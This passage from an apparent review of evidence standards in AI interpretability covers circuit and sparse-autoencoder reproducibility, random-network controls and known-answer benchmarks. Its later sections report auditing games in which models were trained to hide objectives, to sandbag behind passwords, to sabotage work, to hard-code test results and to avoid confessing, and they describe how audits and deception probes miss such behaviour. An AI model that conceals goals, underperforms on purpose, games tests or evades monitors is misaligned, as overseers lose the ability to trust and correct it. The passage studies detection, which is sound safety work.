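Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that counting every edge equally could hide a stable core when the edges around it change. Makou, Niu and colleagues report such a core in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They had five models copy an item that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The items came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. Running the search three times on each model for each of these five conditions gave 75 circuits.

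The circuits for rare items looked different from those for common items and were larger. Concluding from the diagrams alone that the models had a special mechanism for rare words would have been a false finding. The edges that seemed specific to one band also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

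A report of "no difference" is informative only if the test could have detected one. Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, and confirmed that their procedure found the difference. They also calculated the smallest effects that the main test could reliably detect. If circuits had worked better on their own band by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting it, which is a miss rate of 20%.

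*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies the choices an analyst makes, such as the measure of success and the way of disabling edges, and scores the resulting circuits for instability. Their instability score was 0.27, against 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so they did carry information. But the circuits' agreement in what they did was barely better than chance. These results come from one model and one task.

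These two papers may be compatible, because Makou and colleagues change the inputs and keep the search method, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* changes the method. Together they show that low overlap between circuits can mean either harmless redundancy or real disagreement. To find out which, researchers have to run each circuit on the inputs that produced the others.

### Sparse autoencoders from different random starts

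Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which the software generates from a number called a seed. If the autoencoder found the features the model really uses, changing the seed should make little difference. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, but it compared only two seeds.

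Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared individual features across autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. Since each feature is a direction, they measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine with its partner was at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less, for both the pattern that activates it and the direction it adds to the output.

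Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features, and two trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had convincing labels, so a good label doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same feature. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test, but its nearest counterpart in another autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words.

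Consistency also depends on the type of autoencoder. The autoencoders in these comparisons kept a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. An older type, which penalizes activity instead, gave more consistent results. Earlier studies of the older type found more than 90% of features in common, though with smaller autoencoders.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured a reappearance rate for each feature. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, took one as the reference and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its features. The average rate was about 75%. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The 75% can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the studies used different models and different rules for a match.

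The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable features, the autoencoder became only slightly worse at rebuilding the model's activations, even when they removed four times as many of them to make up for how rarely they were active. Of the labels for unstable features, 39% mentioned fragments of words, compared with 11% for stable ones. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

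As a group, the unstable features lay in much the same region of the activation space in every run, although each run divided the region differently, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 true features shared a two-dimensional plane. The autoencoders found the plane, but a typical feature within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A claim about such a region can therefore be sound even if a claim about one feature in it is not.

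A reappearance rate is measured over a stated number of trials, so the arithmetic for material coupons applies to it. If someone picks a feature in advance and it reappears in all of 29 new runs, its rate is at least 90% with 95% confidence. But that confidence is about what training will produce, and the feature may still describe the model poorly. All 96 autoencoders learned from the same text in the same order. A feature caused by a peculiarity of that text would appear in every run, just as a mistake in the stress analysis affects every aircraft of a type. The refusal feature that Kissane and colleagues found with chat transcripts but not with web text could have passed this kind of test. Repeating the training on different text could reveal such a mistake.

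### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009 researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon to show that analyses then in common use could produce false findings. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of its brain appeared related to the photographs. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the researchers had tested each one without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

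*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that AI researchers need the same control and can easily arrange it. A neural network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method finds a learned mechanism there, the finding is false. Adebayo and colleagues had already used this control in 2018 on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomized the network's weights.

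The paper turns the idea into a hypothesis test. In one example, researchers train a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using activations from the language model BERT. They then randomize BERT's weights 100 times, train a new probe each time, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random networks whose probe does at least as well) ÷ 101

This *p*-value is an upper limit on how often chance alone would produce such a result. If four of 100 random networks match the real one, *p* is 5 ÷ 101, or just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If none does, *p* is about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get *p* below 0.05 if none matches the real one.

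Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for random networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were distinguishable. BERT's other layers may still contain the information. A review that contains the word "awful" is probably negative, and even a random network preserves enough of the input for a probe to pick that up. Comparing BERT with random networks separates what it has learned to compute from what was already in the words.

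A random control can also confirm a finding. In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. The initial representations of the words explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The final difference between the trained and random networks was far larger than chance could explain. The model had learned something about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

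### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with weights randomized in several ways, then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model labeled each feature. To score the label, a language model read texts with certain words marked and judged, from the label alone, whether the feature was active on the marked words.

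In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smaller models, the two versions were easier to tell apart. In another control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word appeared. Scores then fell close to chance, so the scoring itself was working. They concluded that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found learned features, and called for routine comparisons with random networks.

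Their data suggest why the scores were so high. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few words. A feature that is active only on the word "nature" is easy to label correctly.

Replies in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, make much the same point. One researcher quoted there blamed the evaluation method and bet that features from random networks would be of much lower quality. Another contributor noted that Anthropic had trained an autoencoder on a random one-layer model in 2023 and could make little sense of any features except those for single words. The replies are a fair defence of sparse autoencoders, but they don't make the score more reliable. If the score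 rewards features for being simple, a high score cannot be evidence that a model learned them.

Repeated runs can detect false findings that the label score misses. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders with different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the labels could still score well.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, each feature's direction stayed at its random starting value throughout training. In another, the pattern that activates each feature did. In a third, the directions could move, but only while their cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. These are the results the researchers highlight:

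| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues reasonably conclude that such benchmarks can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. But the third version isn't fully random, because a cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a concept can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this model's space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. An autoencoder can learn a great deal within that limit, so its good scores are not all false positives. The versions with a completely frozen part are better controls, although their other parts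 still learn something.

### Testing a circuit against random circuits

The natural control for a circuit is a random circuit in the same model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduced an early set of tests for circuits.

The researchers start from a null hypothesis, an assumption they reject only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Here, the assumption is that the proposed circuit would outperform a random circuit less than 90% of the time at matching the full model's behaviour. They build each of 100 random circuits by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit is as large as the proposed one. The test statistic is the number of random circuits that match the full model less closely than the proposed circuit does.

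The *p*-value is the chance of doing at least that well if the true rate were exactly 90%. Beating 95 of the 100 random circuits gives a *p*-value of 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Beating 96 gives 0.024, so the researchers can reject the null hypothesis and claim, with 95% confidence, that the circuit is better than at least 90% of random circuits of its size. A B-basis value uses the same two percentages.

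Shi and colleagues tested six circuits from earlier research. Programmers had built two of them into networks by hand, and researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Two of the discovered circuits outperformed even random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two outperformed random circuits containing 30%.

But beating random circuits is a weak test, and Shi and colleagues also set three stricter ones. The circuit should do the task as well as the full model, removing it should leave nothing in the model that helps with the task, and it should have no unnecessary edges. Both hand-built circuits passed all three tests. Of the discovered circuits, the one for repeating earlier patterns passed two and the one for completing software documentation passed one. The circuits for the year and gift tasks, two of the best known in the field, passed none. Researchers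 could remove about half the edges of the year circuit without making it less faithful to the model.

These strict tests take as their null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it. A test with too few examples would pass almost any circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests for equal performance and for leftover information miss a real defect, so failing one of those tests is more informative than passing it.

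They also found a flaw in a common measure of importance. For the year and gift circuits, disabling the entire model appeared to do less damage than disabling the circuit alone. This happened when the researchers disabled edges by substituting signals from a corrupted prompt, but not when they set the signals to zero. A large effect from disabling a circuit can therefore be an artefact of the substituted signals.

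The 5% threshold assumes that researchers choose a circuit first and test it once. In practice they often scan many candidates and adjust them as results come in, which makes a useless circuit more likely to pass by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) calculates uncertainty ranges that remain valid however often researchers look at the results and change course.

### Limiting false discoveries among many features

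An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features. Keeping the chance of any false positive to at most 5% across that many tests requires a very strict threshold, which would discard many real features. Geneticists, who test thousands of genes at once, often instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those they report.

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Researchers sort their *p*-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. They report the last *p*-value that is within its limit and all the smaller ones. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which argues that flattery and lying share a circuit, applies this to 18 tests across six models, and 14 of them remain significant.

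Screening features is harder because there are far more of them and many respond to similar things. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tried a method called knockoffs, which gives every feature a fake counterpart. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in an autoencoder trained on a small Pythia model, and tested which ones helped to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

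Software generates the fake features without looking at whether the reviews are positive or negative, but makes them correlate with one another, and with the real features, as the real ones do. A classifier then uses all 1,024 to predict the sentiment, and each real feature gets a score equal to its own weight in the classifier minus the weight of its twin. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it. The number of features that lose by a wide margin is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have won by the same margin. The procedure looks for the smallest margin *t* at which

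(1 + number that lose by at least *t*) ÷ (number that win by at least *t*) ≤ 0.10

Enkhbayar's data reached this at a margin of 0.158. Because 129 features won by at least that much, no more than 11 can have lost by as much.

Enkhbayar claims more than this supports. The 10% is an average over many uses of the method, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these particular 129 features are false. The other 383 aren't necessarily noise either, although the paper suggests they are. The method can miss a real feature because its effect is weak or because another feature carries the same information. A feature also counts as a true discovery if it helps to predict sentiment, whether or not the model uses it for that purpose.

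The guarantee also depends on how well the fake features imitate the real ones. Enkhbayar drew the fakes from a bell curve, but real autoencoder features are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of the inputs. The 10% is therefore a target, and nobody has measured the method's actual rate of false findings. Shuffling the sentiment labels, a control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, would be an easy test. No feature has any real connection to shuffled labels, so the method should select nothing at least nine times out of ten.

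## Missed findings measured on models with known answers

Measuring what a method misses requires someone who knows the right answer and keeps it from the investigator. Random controls can't measure misses, and neither can repeated runs, since a method may miss the same thing every time. Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary language model, so researchers make models with known answers, either by building a network around a chosen circuit or by training a model to misbehave in a chosen way.

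### Networks built around a chosen circuit

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that translates readable code into the weights of a transformer, so whoever wrote the program knows exactly which components do what. But compiled networks are very different from trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. A search method could therefore do well on compiled networks and badly on trained ones, or the reverse.

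In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to get more natural weights while keeping the known circuit. They trained 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms. Of the transformers, 85 followed compiled programs, and one followed a simplified version of the circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for the gift task in GPT-2 small. Each step of an algorithm had its own place in the network. During training, the researchers replaced the value of one step in the algorithm with its value from a different input, made the same swap in the network, and penalized the network if the two outputs differed.

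Components outside the intended circuit could still affect the output, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped those components' activations and penalized any resulting change in the output. They trained their main networks until both tests succeeded on every validation example. The stricter training should leave fewer rival explanations of the kind that Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR networks.

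Gupta and colleagues then compared five search methods on 16 of the networks. A method that prunes connections one by one clearly beat one that learns which whole components to keep. Earlier tests had left unclear which of the two was better. The fast approximation that most searches use did poorly, but a refined version of it was competitive with the pruning method.

### One known circuit in a larger benchmark

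*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a network of this type and four ordinary language models. Its tasks cover the gift task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so the benchmark measures how closely circuits of various sizes reproduce each model's preference for the right answer. Researchers can check a circuit's edges directly only in the constructed network, which performs the gift task.

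The score for the known circuit is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge of the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should score 0.5. The table compares some of these scores with results for GPT-2 small on the same task, where 0 means that the circuits matched the model's behaviour perfectly:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (lower is better) |
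|---|---|---|
| Refined approximation, applied to activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Fast approximation, replacing signals with their averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Refined approximation, applied to inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact score for every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Random scores came out at 0.44 instead of 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths between methods probably mean little. The result for exact scoring is harder to dismiss. Exact scoring gave the circuits closest to GPT-2's behaviour, but in the constructed network it ranked a true edge below a false one 72% of the time. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that testing each edge separately may not predict what happens when several edges change together.

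Researchers would choose the exact method based on the GPT-2 results alone, but avoid it based on the known circuit alone. The benchmark has only one known circuit, so researchers can't tell which result is more typical. The best score, 0.81, also doesn't translate directly into a miss rate, which depends on how many of the top-ranked edges the researchers keep.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined the scores of several methods. Another resampled the prompts and discarded edges whose effect switched between helping and hindering, which addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured. On most tasks, these entries matched the model's behaviour as well as the older methods did, or slightly better. However, the entry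 that discarded edges did much worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, scoring 0.45 against 0.09 for the best older method (lower is better). The published results give no known-circuit score for any new entry, so it is unclear whether the new methods find more of the true edges.

The benchmark also tests whether a method can locate a particular quantity inside a model, such as the digit carried in addition. People carry a one when they add 17 and 25, because the units sum to 12, but carry nothing when they add 30 and 47. If researchers have correctly located the carried digit, copying its value from the model's processing of 30 + 47 into its processing of 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

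The best method in these tests is trained on examples of the quantity it is meant to find. When that quantity was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the method's interventions on Llama 3.1 had the predicted effect 77% of the time, averaged across layers. The figure was 66% for selected neurons and 58% for selected sparse autoencoder features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders' features were no better than plain neurons for this purpose.

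In this part of the benchmark, however, the "known" answer is partly a guess. Mueller and colleagues know how people carry digits, but not whether a language model does it the same way. On Gemma 2, the results for the carried digit were no better than chance. The methods may all have missed it, or the model may not represent it.

### Blind audits by people

After Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* asked, "Did our audit catch everything?" An audit of a real model can't answer this, because nobody knows how much there was to catch. In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

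Anthropic held such a game in 2025. The model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Three of the four human teams that investigated found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). That is one miss in four attempts, but all four were on the same model. The count also doesn't show how much interpretability contributed to the three successes.

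*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added models that were not sandbagging (concealing a capability during an evaluation), so false alarms could be counted as well. One team, working with the UK AI Security Institute, prepared five models, two of which scored below their ability on some tests. Each of these two had a password that raised its score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more, so the answer key didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The other three models performed normally but had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

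A separate team spent 160 person-hours on the five models, using transcripts, prompts and deception probes, and classified only one correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have earned by calling every model a sandbagger.

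The probes did better than questioning. They correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, but they also reacted to quirks in models that weren't sandbagging, and the team struggled to decide when to trust them. Taylor and colleagues decline to calculate detection rates from one team and ten models, five of which came from an easier practice game. They are equally cautious about methods they tried after the game, including sparse autoencoders. Some of these looked promising, but the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging.

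Auditors have done much better with models that don't hide their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to conceal it, and added two benign ones. An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor then reviewed its reports and classified all five models correctly within two hours. Flipping a coin for each model would classify all five correctly about 3% of the time.

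The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but that evidence was lost when it averaged and summarized thousands of results. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. This audit relied on behaviour alone, so it gives no miss rate for interpretability, but it shows that an audit can miss something that a tool has already found.

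### AuditBench

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, which makes them unsuitable for large comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B for the agent to investigate, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as constantly flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

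The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from fictional documents that described a model behaving that way. They then trained every model not to confess. Half received a milder form of this training, which only showed them good responses, and half received a stronger form that also penalized confessions.

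The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The investigator did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

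With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, a miss rate of 64.5%. The three best tools used a second language model to write varied prompts and did not look inside the target model. The most successful gave the target pieces of ordinary text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. The other two reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

The five tools that did look inside helped with some models and hindered the agent with others. These are their average effects compared with chat alone:

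| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 percentage points |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types. One internal tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

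Well-organized questioning beat internal methods in this benchmark. Probes had done better than questioning in the sandbagging game, but that result comes mainly from one sandbagger. Neither study supports a general ranking of the methods.

Some of AuditBench's misses were also the agent's fault. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions. A more capable investigator might have followed it up. This should count as a miss when estimating how often the whole audit fails, but it is weak evidence against the autoencoder.

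The most favourable example for sparse autoencoders is a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded once in 16 runs with chat alone and eight times with the autoencoder. It succeeded 15 times with each of two questioning tools, and 14 times with another internal tool, which describes activations in words. This model was also among the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop their tools, so all of these results may be better than the tools would achieve on a new model.

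Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, and wrong guesses don't lower the agent's score as long as one of its ten guesses is right. The scores therefore measure misses but not false alarms. An auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model would do well on this test but be of little use to a developer deciding which models to release.

### Feature labels with doubtful reference answers

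The researchers who plant a behaviour at least know what they planted. Written labels for sparse autoencoder features have reference answers too, but those may be wrong. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to write such labels and compared them with the ones on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. A language model had written the reference labels as well, and yet another graded how well the two matched. The researchers then examined 100 outputs that had received a score of zero:

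| Reason for the zero | Share of outputs |
|---|---|
| Poor reference label | 43.5% |
| Genuine mistake by the trained model | 27% |
| Feature too rarely active to describe reliably | 18% |
| Mistake by the grader | 11% |

One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". The reference label described it as technical terms related to computing. The trained model correctly described it as phrases that express comparison or contrast, and received a score of zero.

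Li and colleagues conclude that automatic scores may underestimate the trained model. That seems right, but the 27% figure makes the model look better than it was. It leaves out the outputs for rarely active features, which they also classify as the model's errors, though harder to avoid. Anyone relying on a label as safety evidence would count these errors too, however difficult the feature was, which brings the share to 45%.

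The researchers also checked only the zeros, so they could find correct labels that the grader had rejected but not wrong labels that it had accepted. Wrong labels could easily pass, because the trained model learned from reference labels of the same kind and may have picked up their mistakes. The grader's instructions were to choose the top grade whenever it was unsure between the top two. When a person compared 100 pairs of outputs, the grader agreed exactly with 64 of the person's preferences and directly contradicted three. The published 81% agreement includes partial credit for near misses.

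In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people judge the labels. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. Each gave a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and software extended their judgements to the rest. Depending on the researcher, 45% to 51% of the features were classed as "well explained". Most of the others were classed as "noisy", meaning the examples that activated them had no coherent pattern, so rewriting their labels can't fix them.

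To test these judgements, Kim and colleagues compiled reference answers for the 233 features that at least one of the researchers had categorized by hand. An automatic rule based on standard label scores classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The three researchers did much better, recognizing 67% to 87% of the noisy features.

Over all five categories, however, individual researchers did hardly better than the automatic rule. Kim and colleagues used a score that weights each category equally, with 1 as a perfect result. The rule scored 0.36, the individual researchers 0.37 to 0.41, and the three together 0.62. Most of the individual errors came from the software. Labels the researchers assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while those the software extended scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The software assigned more than 99% of the categories, so the finding that about half of the features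 are well explained is a rough estimate.

The reference answers are not independent ground truth, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. One of the paper's authors and a language model labelled the 233 features separately, and the author then consulted the model's reasons before deciding the final answers. The features were also harder than average, because the system directs people to cases that are ambiguous for its classifier, so the error rates don't apply to all 16,384 features.

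A feature's label can look right by itself even when the feature misses some of the cases the label describes. One of the researchers found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Someone who used the first feature to detect every word beginning with "sta" would miss one of the most common, and would discover the gap only by comparing the two features.

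### Planted and natural behaviours

A miss rate from an auditing game is useful as safety evidence only if it also applies to behaviours that nobody planted, and planted behaviours may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be easier to get full performance from models trained to underperform unless given a password than from models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

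Planted flaws may also be harder to find than accidental ones. The sandbagging team trained its models directly to underperform, so they could do so without writing out reasoning that a monitor could have read. Taylor and colleagues think this may make them harder to detect than models that start sandbagging by accident. AuditBench's models were specifically trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental flaw might not have had that training.

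How researchers plant a behaviour can greatly affect how often a tool misses it. Averaged across tools, the AuditBench agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs when the model had learned it from documents and had the milder training against confession. It found the same 14 behaviours in 22.2% of runs when the model had learned them from conversations and had the stronger training. A material's design value likewise depends on how the supplier made it, but suppliers work to a written specification. Natural misbehaviour has no specification, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which type of training best represents future models.

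A large number of runs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. AuditBench has 896 runs for each tool, but they involve only 14 behaviours and one base model. An agent that always found five of the behaviours and never found the other nine would succeed in 36% of runs, nearly the same rate as chat alone. More runs on the same behaviours would make that percentage more precise, but would not show whether the agent would find other behaviours.

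The real results lean in this direction. With chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. When it instead had transcripts from another automated auditor, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Runs on the same behaviour resemble one another, as do specimens from the same batch of carbon-fibre fabric, so a confidence interval that treated all 896 runs as independent would be too narrow.

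Treating the 14 behaviours as the sample would be more realistic, but it would still assume that they are typical of the behaviours an auditor needs to find. The researchers could include only behaviours they had thought of and knew how to train.

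## How much of a model is covered, and how detectors err in use

Researchers can measure how much of an ordinary model a method accounts for, without planting behaviours or deciding in advance what the method should find. For sparse autoencoders, the usual measure is reconstruction error.

### Activation that no feature explains

The vector *ĥ* that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds from its features only approximates the original activation *h*, and the difference between the two is activation that no feature explains. Researchers add it up over many tokens and report it as a share of the variance:

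unexplained share = sum of |*h* − *ĥ*|² ÷ sum of |*h* − *h̄*|²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A share of 0 means a perfect copy, and a share of 1 means the autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average. The formula squares the distances, so errors look smaller than they are. At an unexplained share of 10%, the error is typically about a third of the activation's distance from the average, since √0.10 is 0.32.

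*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features. All three explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Their features may account for more or less than that share of what the model does, because the size of an error is a poor guide to its importance.

In a simplified example, an activation has only two numbers. The first is −10 or 10, depending on the topic of the text. The second is −1 or 1, and the model refuses a request when it is 1. An autoencoder that copies the first number exactly and always sets the second to zero leaves only 1 ÷ (100 + 1), or about 1%, of the variance unexplained. Yet a model running on its output would lack the information that determines which requests it refuses.

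Researchers therefore also run the model on reconstructed activations and measure how much worse it predicts text. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-4 and an autoencoder of 16 million features in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The altered GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

This test is closer to what matters, but its result is still an average. Suppose the substitution ruins a behaviour that affects one token in 10,000, raising the prediction error on those tokens by 5 units without changing the rest. The average rises by 0.0005, too little to notice. Deception in a mostly honest model could easily be that rare.

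### Missing concepts and unexplained prompts

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether particular concepts that ought to have a feature had one. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but they found matching features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. Because the list of boroughs is complete, the other 40% is a real miss rate, though only for boroughs. They also found that concepts that were rare in the training data were less likely to have their own features, which is a bad sign for anyone looking for rare and dangerous behaviour.

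In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to trace how features combine. An attribution graph shows the features active on a single prompt and how strongly each one influences the others and the answer. To draw it, researchers replace part of the model with components that are easier to interpret. Anything those components fail to reproduce appears in the graph as an unexplained error node.

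*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that these graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Few interpretability papers include a failure rate like this, and it helps readers decide whether the method is worth trying. But the researchers chose the prompts and judged which graphs were satisfying, and a satisfying graph can still be wrong.

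None of these figures limits how much a method could have missed. The autoencoder in the two-number example explained 99% of the variance but lost the only thing a safety researcher would have cared about. The borough test works only for concepts that someone can list. A B-basis value does limit the share of weak material, because the coupons are a sample from a defined population. Researchers can't draw such a sample from a language model, because nobody has a list of everything it represents.

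### Deception probes on new data

Detectors are easier to score because they classify each case as yes or no. A probe gives each reply a number, and its users choose a threshold above which it flags the reply. With labelled replies, they can then count false alarms and misses.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025). They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using simple contrasts, such as the same model told to be honest or dishonest. Their test scenarios included a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. They set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would trigger an alarm. At that setting, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies, a miss rate of 1% to 5%.

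These are proper error rates, with the threshold stated, but the 1% applies to ordinary chat. An honest reply in a conversation about insider trading might set off the probe more often. The miss rate also depends on the kind of label that Smith and colleagues question, since a model in a staged scenario may only be role-playing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged that the probe did not perform well enough to be a robust defence against deception.

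*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) retested several versions of these probes on new data, and a single probe's scores varied widely between tests. The paper's subtitle names role-play failures and spurious correlations. A probe relies on a spurious correlation when it responds to something that merely accompanied lying in its training examples. The paper proposes a new probe trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, arranged to remove such correlations.

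One of the retested probes comes from asking the model, without any context, "Are you being deceptive?" and comparing its activations for "Yes" and "No". The direction that worked in experiments was the opposite of what people would expect. Without labelled cases to test the probe on, its builders might have read every score backwards.

### Detecting requests for cyberattacks

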